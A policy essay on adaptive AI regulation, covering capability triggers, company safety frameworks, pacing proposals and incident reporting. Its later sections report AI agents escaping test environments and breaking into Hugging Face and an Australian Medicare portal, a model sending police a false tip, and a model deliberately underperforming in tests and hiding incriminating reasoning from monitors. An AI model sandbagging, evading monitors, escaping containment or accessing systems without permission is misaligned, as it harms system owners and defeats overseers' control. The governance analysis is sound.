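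Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, count sandboxes among the main tools for keeping AI rules up to date. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that US agencies can already grant waivers, run pilot programmes and use time-limited experimental powers. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that companies raised about 15% more capital after they entered it. This is good evidence that sandboxes help companies, but it doesn't show that the regulator learned enough to write better rules. A sandbox would suit an AI tutor in two school districts, but would be a poor way to learn about agents that can break out of a test environment.

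### How often planned reviews change anything

The longest record comes from US air quality regulation. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common pollutants by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. The table counts the agency's final decisions on the health-based limits for four of these pollutants.

| Pollutant | Final decisions, 1979 to 2024 | Decisions that changed the limit |
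|---|---|---|
| Particulate matter | 6 | 5 |
| Ozone | 6 | 4 |
| Lead | 2 | 1 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3 | 0 |

The EPA changed the limit in 10 of the 17 reviews it finished, including one in 1979 that loosened the limit for ozone. But the law called for 40 reviews of these four pollutants by the end of 2025, so the agency completed fewer than half. It left the 1978 lead limit in place for 30 years before cutting it by 90%. Several of the reviews happened only because campaigners sued. A review date in an AI law would likewise do little unless someone could enforce it.

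The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug conditionally on early signs, such as shrinking tumours, if the company then runs a further trial. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 such approvals for more than five years. In 20 cases the later trial showed that patients lived longer or better. The agency gave full approval in 29 cases, at least nine of them without that proof. Companies withdrew ten, and seven were still undecided. Even with new trial results, the agency often accepted weaker evidence than it might have required, perhaps because doctors and patients already relied on the drugs.

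Aviation does better without a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, which it cannot enforce. The transport department must respond to each one addressed to it within 90 days. The board says that recipients across all forms of transport have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Unlike AI regulators, aviation regulators have a long record of well-investigated accidents to draw on and investigators who don't work for the industry.

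### A trigger rule, step by step

Triggers are the only one of the five methods that can tighten a rule without a fresh decision, which is why they appeal to people who expect AI to move faster than Congress. A complete trigger has seven parts. Here is a hypothetical one for hacking ability:

1. Measure: the share of 100 hacking tasks that a model completes without human help.
2. Measurer: CAISI, using tasks that the developer has never seen.
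3. Threshold: the model counts as dangerous if a well-equipped attacker could use it to complete half of the tasks.
4. Margin for error: the restriction starts at a measured score of 30%.
5. Action: the developer may not release the model, and may run it only in an isolated environment.
6. Override: the commerce secretary may suspend the restriction for 30 days, but has to give Congress written reasons.
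7. Lifting: the restriction ends once CAISI's own attackers, working against the developer's safeguards, complete fewer than 5% of the tasks. CAISI has 60 days to run this test.

The gap between 50% and 30% allows for two possibilities. Attackers may have better tools than CAISI, and luck affects any single test. Suppose a model with which attackers could complete 50% of the tasks would average only 40% in CAISI's tests. With 100 tasks, that model will usually score between 30% and 50%. The table compares it with a safer model that averages 25%.

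| Restriction starts at a score of | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of restricting the safer model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Almost none |
| 40% | 46% | About 0.1% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 15% |

A rule that took effect only at the danger level would miss this model nearly every time. Acting at 30% catches it but causes some false alarms. Using more tasks would reduce both kinds of error. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 35%, CAISI would miss the dangerous model about 2% of the time and almost never restrict the safer one. However, good hacking tasks are expensive to write, and they become less useful as tests once models have trained on them.

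### Where triggers break

Models outgrow the tests used to measure them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also raises the concern that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination. The company therefore built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Scores on such a small set are imprecise. A model that solved 10 of the 20 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

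Developers usually test their own models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's own triggers, a group of OpenAI leaders assesses each model and recommends what to do. Top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of these people work for a company that loses money if the model fails the assessment. An outside tester removes that conflict, but a model can still distort its own score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

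The threshold may be vague. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Experts could disagree about how many systems count as "many." Triggers that depend on an incident have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting serious cyber incidents, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

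The action a rule triggers can be too weak or too strong. Under one proposal for compulsory CAISI tests, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline. If the action is very severe, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model is just below the threshold. A milder first step, such as compulsory isolation during testing, is easier for officials to apply promptly.

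The rules for overriding and lifting a restriction deserve as much care as the threshold. If the president can dismiss the person who runs the test, as happened to CAISI's head in April, the written override procedure hardly matters. A restriction with no test for lifting it could stay in force after the danger has passed, particularly if defenders have fixed the flaws that the model could once exploit.

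### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Company safety frameworks are the only AI triggers with a track record. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

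Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company replaced the "binary trigger" with more flexible responses, and one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review. It separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what the company will do itself, and has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

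The executive's argument follows the same logic as the payoff table for two racing developers, in which a company that stops alone loses its market while the danger continues. That is a good reason not to make an unconditional pledge, but a weaker reason to withdraw one, since Anthropic already had competitors when it made its pledge in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some no longer trust any developer's safety commitments.

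State law offered little protection against the change. SB 53 makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish, but a developer that rewrites its framework only has to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. California then enforces the new version, even if it is weaker. Anthropic's version list shows three more revisions by 26 May, which made four versions in about three months. Customers, regulators and rivals can't plan around a trigger that its owner may rewrite at any time, though a company that learns quickly may have good reasons to revise often.

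### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI kept its trigger, and a model reached it in August 2026. For a Critical model, the framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision on Astra |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out the Critical level, and paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
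| 18 August | Many of these workloads were still paused, and its largest planned training run remained on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | It designated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It began the release, with the most advanced hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers |

The measuring part of the trigger worked fairly well. OpenAI announced its suspicion in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after reaching it, without waiting for certainty. When the public test stopped being informative, experts took over and watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and an operating system and combine them into working attacks.

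OpenAI never announced a complete stop to Astra's development, so its action was milder than the word "halt" suggests. A defender of the company can say that the framework required a stop only for a model that had reached the Critical level, and only until safeguards existed. On 7 August OpenAI merely couldn't rule that level out, and it had written and tested the safeguards by the time it made the formal finding. But this defence depends heavily on the date of the finding, which OpenAI chose, and the large training run restarted four days before that date.

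The standard for lifting the restriction was also missing. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore had no previously published standard for checking OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was safe enough. The company's figures leave room for doubt. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt were independent and nothing else stopped the attacker, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other defences, including automatic filters, tighter limits on suspicious accounts, and monitoring of the model's written reasoning. That monitoring has become less reliable because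 Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor did.

The trigger still had real effects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation, delays to research, and monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the July attack on Hugging Face had already led to a two-week pause in some training. The episode took 27 days from the first warning to the release. A legislature could not have passed a rule in that time, so a trigger written in advance did more than a new law could have. The trigger would have been much more convincing if an outside body had had the power to say no.

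### Laws that wait for an event

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, wants legislatures to write such triggers into statutes. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, he argues that companies' own commitments are insufficient because they don't cover every developer, carry no penalties and let private companies judge what is enough. He would have politicians pass laws now for several possible futures. One set would bring extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich if jobs disappeared, and another would bring better sick leave and lower corporate subsidies if jobs grew. Sliding scales would adjust the amounts, and stricter safety duties would apply as models became more capable.

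*How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, a shorter version of the proposal in the Financial Times, suggests taking many benchmarks from reliable government statistics and letting courts settle disputes about whether a trigger has occurred. It mentions existing trigger laws on abortion, rent control and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Several states would end their Medicaid expansions if the federal government paid less than 90% of the cost. That trigger is easy to apply because federal law sets the percentage.

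AI's effects are harder to isolate. US unemployment jumped from 4.4% in March 2020 to almost 15% in April because of the pandemic. An AI law triggered by the unemployment rate would have taken effect that spring for reasons unrelated to AI. Extra benefits might have been welcome anyway, but a tax on AI companies would have fallen on firms that hadn't caused the job losses. A law that counted only jobs lost to AI would avoid this problem, but it would create a dispute over the cause of every dismissal. Courts are also slow. Anthropic sued over its supply chain label in March 2026, and in November the two sides were still arguing about a rehearing.

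Conditional statutes suit responses that would be sensible whatever caused the change, such as benefits that rise with unemployment. For dangerous capabilities, a direct test of the model is a better trigger than a social statistic, which changes only after the harm has occurred. A later legislature could still repeal the law before it took effect, but only by a public vote, which is a higher barrier than the one Anthropic faced.

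### A formula for slowing down

In August 2026, the forecasters at AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the US government to control the speed of frontier development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would start with the simplest and move towards the more demanding ones, choosing either the second or the third:

1. A temporary pause, for example by making developers use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
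2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for building more capable AI.
3. A rule that developers may use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A limit on each company's risk of an irreversible AI takeover, perhaps 1% a month, with outside assessors to estimate it.

The second option would be a drastic change, close to the 75% share for users that Thayer wants in a voluntary accord. The government would adjust the shares as it measured how fast capabilities grew. Because safety research is hard to tell from ordinary research, the proposal would require developers to publish nearly all of the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to build better products would then be giving its discoveries to its rivals.

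The third option adapts to the speed of AI progress without requiring a test of danger. Developers lose little while AI improves slowly, because a nine-month-old model is almost as good as a new one. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, the old model is far worse and the rule slows them a lot. People who doubt that this will happen can accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

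These options trade ease of measurement against relevance. An auditor can check how a company uses its chips, but the company might use its 5% for very dangerous work. The risk limit addresses the danger directly and would reward a developer for choosing a safer design. But it depends on the judgement of assessors, whom companies will lobby. A hostile government could also use those judgements to punish a company it disliked. The suggested limit is very loose. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months would have a combined chance of disaster of about 42%. The paper acknowledges that aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours.

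They would begin strict pacing roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They admit that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached that milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. They would also try mild versions now, such as a 5% to 20% minimum for safety research, so that institutions learn how to run strict ones. They respond to the China objection by estimating that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, so the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if necessary. That leaves less time than it seems, because a government would need to notice China's progress and reverse its own rule within the same year. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit has a firmer mathematical basis, but it doesn't include a foreign rival.

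### Licensed private regulators

A government could also leave the updating of rules to private regulators, as Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The state would set targets, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to meet them. Each AI company would have to hire one. These regulators could replace an outdated test in weeks and pay technical staff more than a government can. The state would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to meet the targets.

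The weak point is that companies choose and pay their regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. A private regulator of AI that failed a client's model might lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Officials can prevent this only if they know enough to recognise when a regulator is too lenient, so they still need expertise under this scheme.

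California has adopted a much weaker version. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. An earlier draft would have set up a state commission on AI standards, according to the California State Assembly. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the job to an existing agency. By 1 January 2028, that agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. It must review the criteria regularly and revise them as technology and industry practice change.

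Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Verifiers may charge market rates, but a client can't make payment depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives careful developers a modest reason to get an audit, but careless ones can decline. SB 813 is therefore better understood as a way to build a profession of AI auditors than as regulation by private bodies. A later law could make the audits compulsory.

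### Stability for companies

Rules that change also cost more to follow. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a compliance system that would last five years under a fixed rule, which works out to $20 million a year. If there is a 30% chance each year that officials rewrite the rule and make the system useless, it lasts 2.8 years on average and costs $36 million a year. A frontier developer would hardly notice the increase, but a hospital supplier or a small company that builds on someone else's model might.

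*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) objects to the belief that fast technological change requires equally fast lawmaking. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, favour frequent updates but concede that these can leave companies unsure of their duties and give industry more chances to capture the regulator. Each revision is another chance to lobby, and large companies can afford to lobby on every one.

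Skladany replies that adaptive laws can be more stable than ordinary ones, because companies would know in advance what follows from each event. This is true of automatic rules, since a developer can plan for a restriction that starts at a published score and begin work on safeguards as its models approach that score. But developers can't plan for a regulator that may rewrite the rule after any review, and they had even less chance to plan for the improvised restrictions of mid-2026, which followed no published rule.

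Legislators can therefore divide a law according to how quickly each part goes out of date. Liability, the duty to report and the right of appeal could stay fixed for many years. Test questions have to change constantly, and developers shouldn't see them beforehand. Thresholds fall in between. An agency could change them once a year with six months' notice, and more quickly if testers found a danger that the existing threshold didn't cover. The notice period would do little harm for most products, but Astra went from a first warning to release in less than a month, so the agency would probably use the faster procedure regularly.

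## Can governments notice and respond in time?

Reactive governance means watching developments and acting on problems once they appear, without rules fixed beforehand. A lot of ordinary law works this way. Nobody has to predict which shop will cheat its customers if officials hear about it quickly and can make the shop repay them. A successful reaction has six steps:

1. A harmful event occurs.
2. Someone detects it.
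3. Someone tells the government.
4. Officials understand what happened.
5. They act.
6. Their action works.

The delays add up, and a failure at any step prevents the response. If each of the five steps after the event independently had a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

Governments can wait for a harm to occur and then react if the harm is visible, limited and reversible, and if they respond before the next one. Harm from a chatbot that quotes customers the wrong price usually meets these conditions. Harm from a model that helped someone release a dangerous virus would not, because the government might not notice the release until there was an epidemic.

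### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Its investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The table counts days from the first of these actions.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since 9 July |
|---|---|---|
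| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | 7 |
| 21 July | OpenAI said that its models were responsible | 12 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training | 40 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports | 48 |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation | 62 |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House accord | 82 |
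| 16 October | Federal agencies published voluntary guidance on such incidents | 99 |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | 130 |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, raised the alarm rather than OpenAI, which had developed the agent. Gokmen's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue as saying the company had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. A company with weaker monitoring might not have noticed the attack. The behaviour behind it had formed in May, according to Otto's *OpenAI* (2026), so OpenAI could have acted earlier. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

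The harm was visible and limited, and most of it was probably reversible. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and Hugging Face reported no effect on its other public models and datasets.

But the next incident came before the government had done much. On 20 September, nine days before the accord, another OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

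Until the accord, Washington's public response to the attack consisted mostly of questions. Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI's admission. Hawley's letter followed seven weeks later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports separate queries from other lawmakers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. That day a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation of several AI companies, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which would mean it wasn't a reaction to the attack.

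California reacted most forcefully, using existing laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which no court has yet tested. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company worth around $1 trillion. The injunction the state is seeking matters more because it could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

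A private group has also asked a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Hawley would go further and make developers pay for any damage their systems cause. Courts could consider either remedy without a new AI agency, but they would still need months or years to decide.

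### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read some non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. The dates below are in Australian time, but the break-in happened on 18 June in American time.

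| Stage | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Officials received the warning, confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

The government accounted for only five of the 88 days. A requirement to report within 72 hours of 12 August would have brought OpenAI's warning forward by 26 days, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

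Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to learn more before contacting anyone, but he now thinks it is better to send partial information early. That is sensible, because the owner of a system can often shut it down without knowing exactly how someone got in.

Officials made mistakes too. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips, and nobody noticed the message for about 36 hours. Nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute or the prime minister's office for nine days. The institute heard only after a minister's representative asked whether the agency had contacted it. Australia had built some of the capacity that *Radical Optionality* recommends, but had not connected it to the officials who handled the breach.

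On 18 September a briefing for the minister called the incident "low impact" and found no regulatory implications. The government now plans an AI safety law for 2027. The "low impact" rating and the planned law are both defensible, because the break-in did little damage but showed that a developer could lose control of an agent inside a foreign government's system and not know for weeks. Officials who rate incidents only by their damage will miss warnings of this kind.

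The agency's security chief also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Secrecy makes sense until the flaw is fixed. After that, it mainly protects the company and the agency from embarrassment, so a reporting law should specify when incidents become public.

### What incident reports can miss

American officials began to address reporting in October, when Trump's Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and repair the damage. The Force called this a national security duty but did not specify a penalty or a way to check compliance (UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*). On 17 October its head, Jay Clayton, said it was still considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)).

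The day before, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, had published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA, the federal agency that handles civilian cybersecurity. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. It also recommends that, after such an incident, the developer preserve evidence and strengthen containment before restarting the agent.

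This definition is much wider than California's. As Hoefer explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), an escape counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed, and developers can also report near-misses. That should give officials more warnings while the damage is still small. The definition leaves out agents that an attacker has tricked into misbehaving, so officials need to collect those cases separately.

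A developer can report only what it has noticed. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May break-in by its Gemini model. Both figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by a security company's co-founder, who has a commercial interest in better monitoring. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a government that wants faster warnings must also require developers to search their records regularly.

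OpenAI said its search for other incidents was costing more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 graphics processors. CAISI's annual funding of about $15 million would pay for about 30 days of that search. Developers will therefore have to do most of the searching, while officials check samples and test whether the search finds incidents the officials already know about.

Even compulsory reporting can be slow, and a deadline doesn't achieve much without a penalty or the staff to meet it. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, must notify Australia's privacy regulator of serious data breaches. An audit found that it sent 117 of 165 notices at least 50 days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's 29 days were fairly quick by comparison. The audit also found that the agency processed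 only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

Penalties can discourage honest reporting, because a report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. California says OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages, as Smalley reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Whoever is right, other developers will probably consult their lawyers before voluntarily disclosing their own incidents.

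Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI version could protect companies that report near-misses but leave them liable for actual damage, such as what happened to Hugging Face. This would encourage companies to report early.

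Public monitoring can supplement reports, but it depends on what becomes public. Perset and colleagues recommend tools such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from the news. The monitor could not have recorded the Medicare breach before late September, when the prime minister announced it. Such a tool also has trouble with gradual harms, such as pupils no longer learning to write, because there is no single event for the news to report.

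Some incidents will be over before any official reads a report. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). If California's account is correct, the run of 20 September is a mild example, because the monitors raised an alarm within minutes and the delay came from waiting for a person. A rule requiring developers to stop a run automatically after an alarm would have ended it two hours sooner. Such a rule would also interrupt some harmless runs, and developers would be tempted to make their alarms less sensitive.

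### How far AI moves during the delay

The faster AI progresses, the more a slow response matters. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months when the required success rate is 80%. The table shows how much longer the tasks would become during each of three delays.

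| Delay | Length | If the doubling time is four months | If it is seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, from break-in to shutdown | 88 days | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| US incident guidance, from proposal to publication | 15 months | 13 times | 4.4 times |
| One full term of Congress | 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

The second row counts from July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan recommended work on incident response. NIST held its workshop in May 2026 and helped publish the voluntary practices in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A statute can easily take the two years shown in the last row, and agencies may then need several more years to write detailed rules. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says Congress has "maybe a year" left to act (Common Dreams). If he is right, a bill that needs a full two-year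 term would pass about a year too late.

These figures make some problems look worse than they are. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and danger doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a level the best models reached in the spring, so nobody can confirm that the pace has held since. And some laws still work as models improve. For example, a duty to report escapes applies equally to a model that works for an hour and one that works for a month.

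Evidence about particular models goes out of date faster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that four leading chatbots would give testers information useful for planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the tests were done months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer models were safer, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Senators can't tell from the office's report whether the newer models are safer. Repeating the tests on each major new model would help them more than another long report.

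### Laws that followed disasters

Legislatures can move much faster after a disaster. In the autumn of 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid without testing the product for safety. Congress had been debating a stronger drug law since 1933, and it passed one about eight months after the deaths. The law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

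That law later protected Americans from most of the harm that the sedative thalidomide did elsewhere. Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the drug because she wanted better evidence of its safety. A West German company had begun to sell it in 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Doctors took four years to find the cause, but the company withdrew the drug in West Germany within two weeks of a doctor's warning. As with the Medicare portal, most of the delay came before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

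Kelsey's story reached the front page of the Washington Post on 15 July 1962, and President Kennedy signed new drug amendments 87 days later. Congress could act so quickly because Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill that came out of hearings on drug prices. The amendments tightened safety rules, but their best-known provision made companies prove that a drug worked, even though thalidomide did help people sleep and the problem was that it injured children.

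The new requirement was useful, since many older drugs turned out not to work. But *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated that the amendments more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year, though other researchers attribute part of the decline to other causes. Congress had used public alarm about drug safety to settle an older argument about whether companies should have to prove their drugs worked.

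Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is a clearer case of a law that missed much of the problem. That May, a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, and by late July Parliament had banned pit bulls and three other types of dog. Officials had to identify pit bulls largely by their appearance, and the ban did nothing about bites from other dogs. Tulloch and colleagues (2021) found that the rate of hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018. That doesn't show what would have happened without the ban, but it is hard to call the law a success.

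The Act had a better provision, which made it an offence to let any dog get dangerously out of control in public. After an AI disaster, legislators could likewise prohibit dangerous conduct, such as running agents without adequate containment. If they banned only the model responsible, another developer might have one with the same abilities within months, whereas a rule about conduct would apply to both models.

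### Should legislators draft the next law now?

Wiblin wants people to write good legislation while they still have time to think. He expects that willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater after the next shock than it is now. That shock could be another escape that interrupts services people use every day, an attack that disables critical infrastructure, a rogue AI that nobody can fully shut down, or a pandemic caused by AI.

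Wiblin also expects the politics to change in ways that make bad law more likely. People may be angry enough to want to disrupt AI companies for its own sake, whereas legislators have so far tried to improve safety with as little disruption as possible. More legislators who know little about AI will get involved. Politicians will also have to explain their plan to the public in a simple message, which he guesses will be "ban superintelligence".

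A slogan like that could make a very bad statute. Since Trump's order in September, federal agencies have used "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so a hurried ban that used the official term could cover a spam filter. A definition based on tested abilities would avoid this, but writing and debating the tests takes months. It also takes months to decide which agency may order a shutdown, how a company can appeal and who pays for a mistaken order.

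The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 support Wiblin's proposal, because in both cases Congress had a bill to work from. They also show its main danger, which is that people who draft a law before a disaster want something from it and can later present their old plan as the answer to whatever happened. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, included surveillance powers that officials had sought for years.

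Open drafting would reduce this danger. A committee could publish several short bills for different kinds of shock, hear from their opponents now, and record which problem each clause is meant to solve. After an outage caused by escaped agents, for example, it could propose the clauses on containment and leave those on biological weapons for later. Having the law expire after perhaps 18 months would give legislators a chance to fix what they got wrong. Unlike a trigger, a draft has no effect until Congress votes, so members can still check whether it fits the event.

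Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the chatbot tests, is preparing hearings in the new Congress, and these would be a natural place to start preparing a bill. The work would cost little beyond staff time, even if the disaster never came. But a prepared bill only shortens the time between a disaster and the law. In a pandemic, even a law passed the next morning would come too late for the people already infected. For such harms, legislators have to put the most important safeguards into force before the disaster, while many voters still doubt that they need them.
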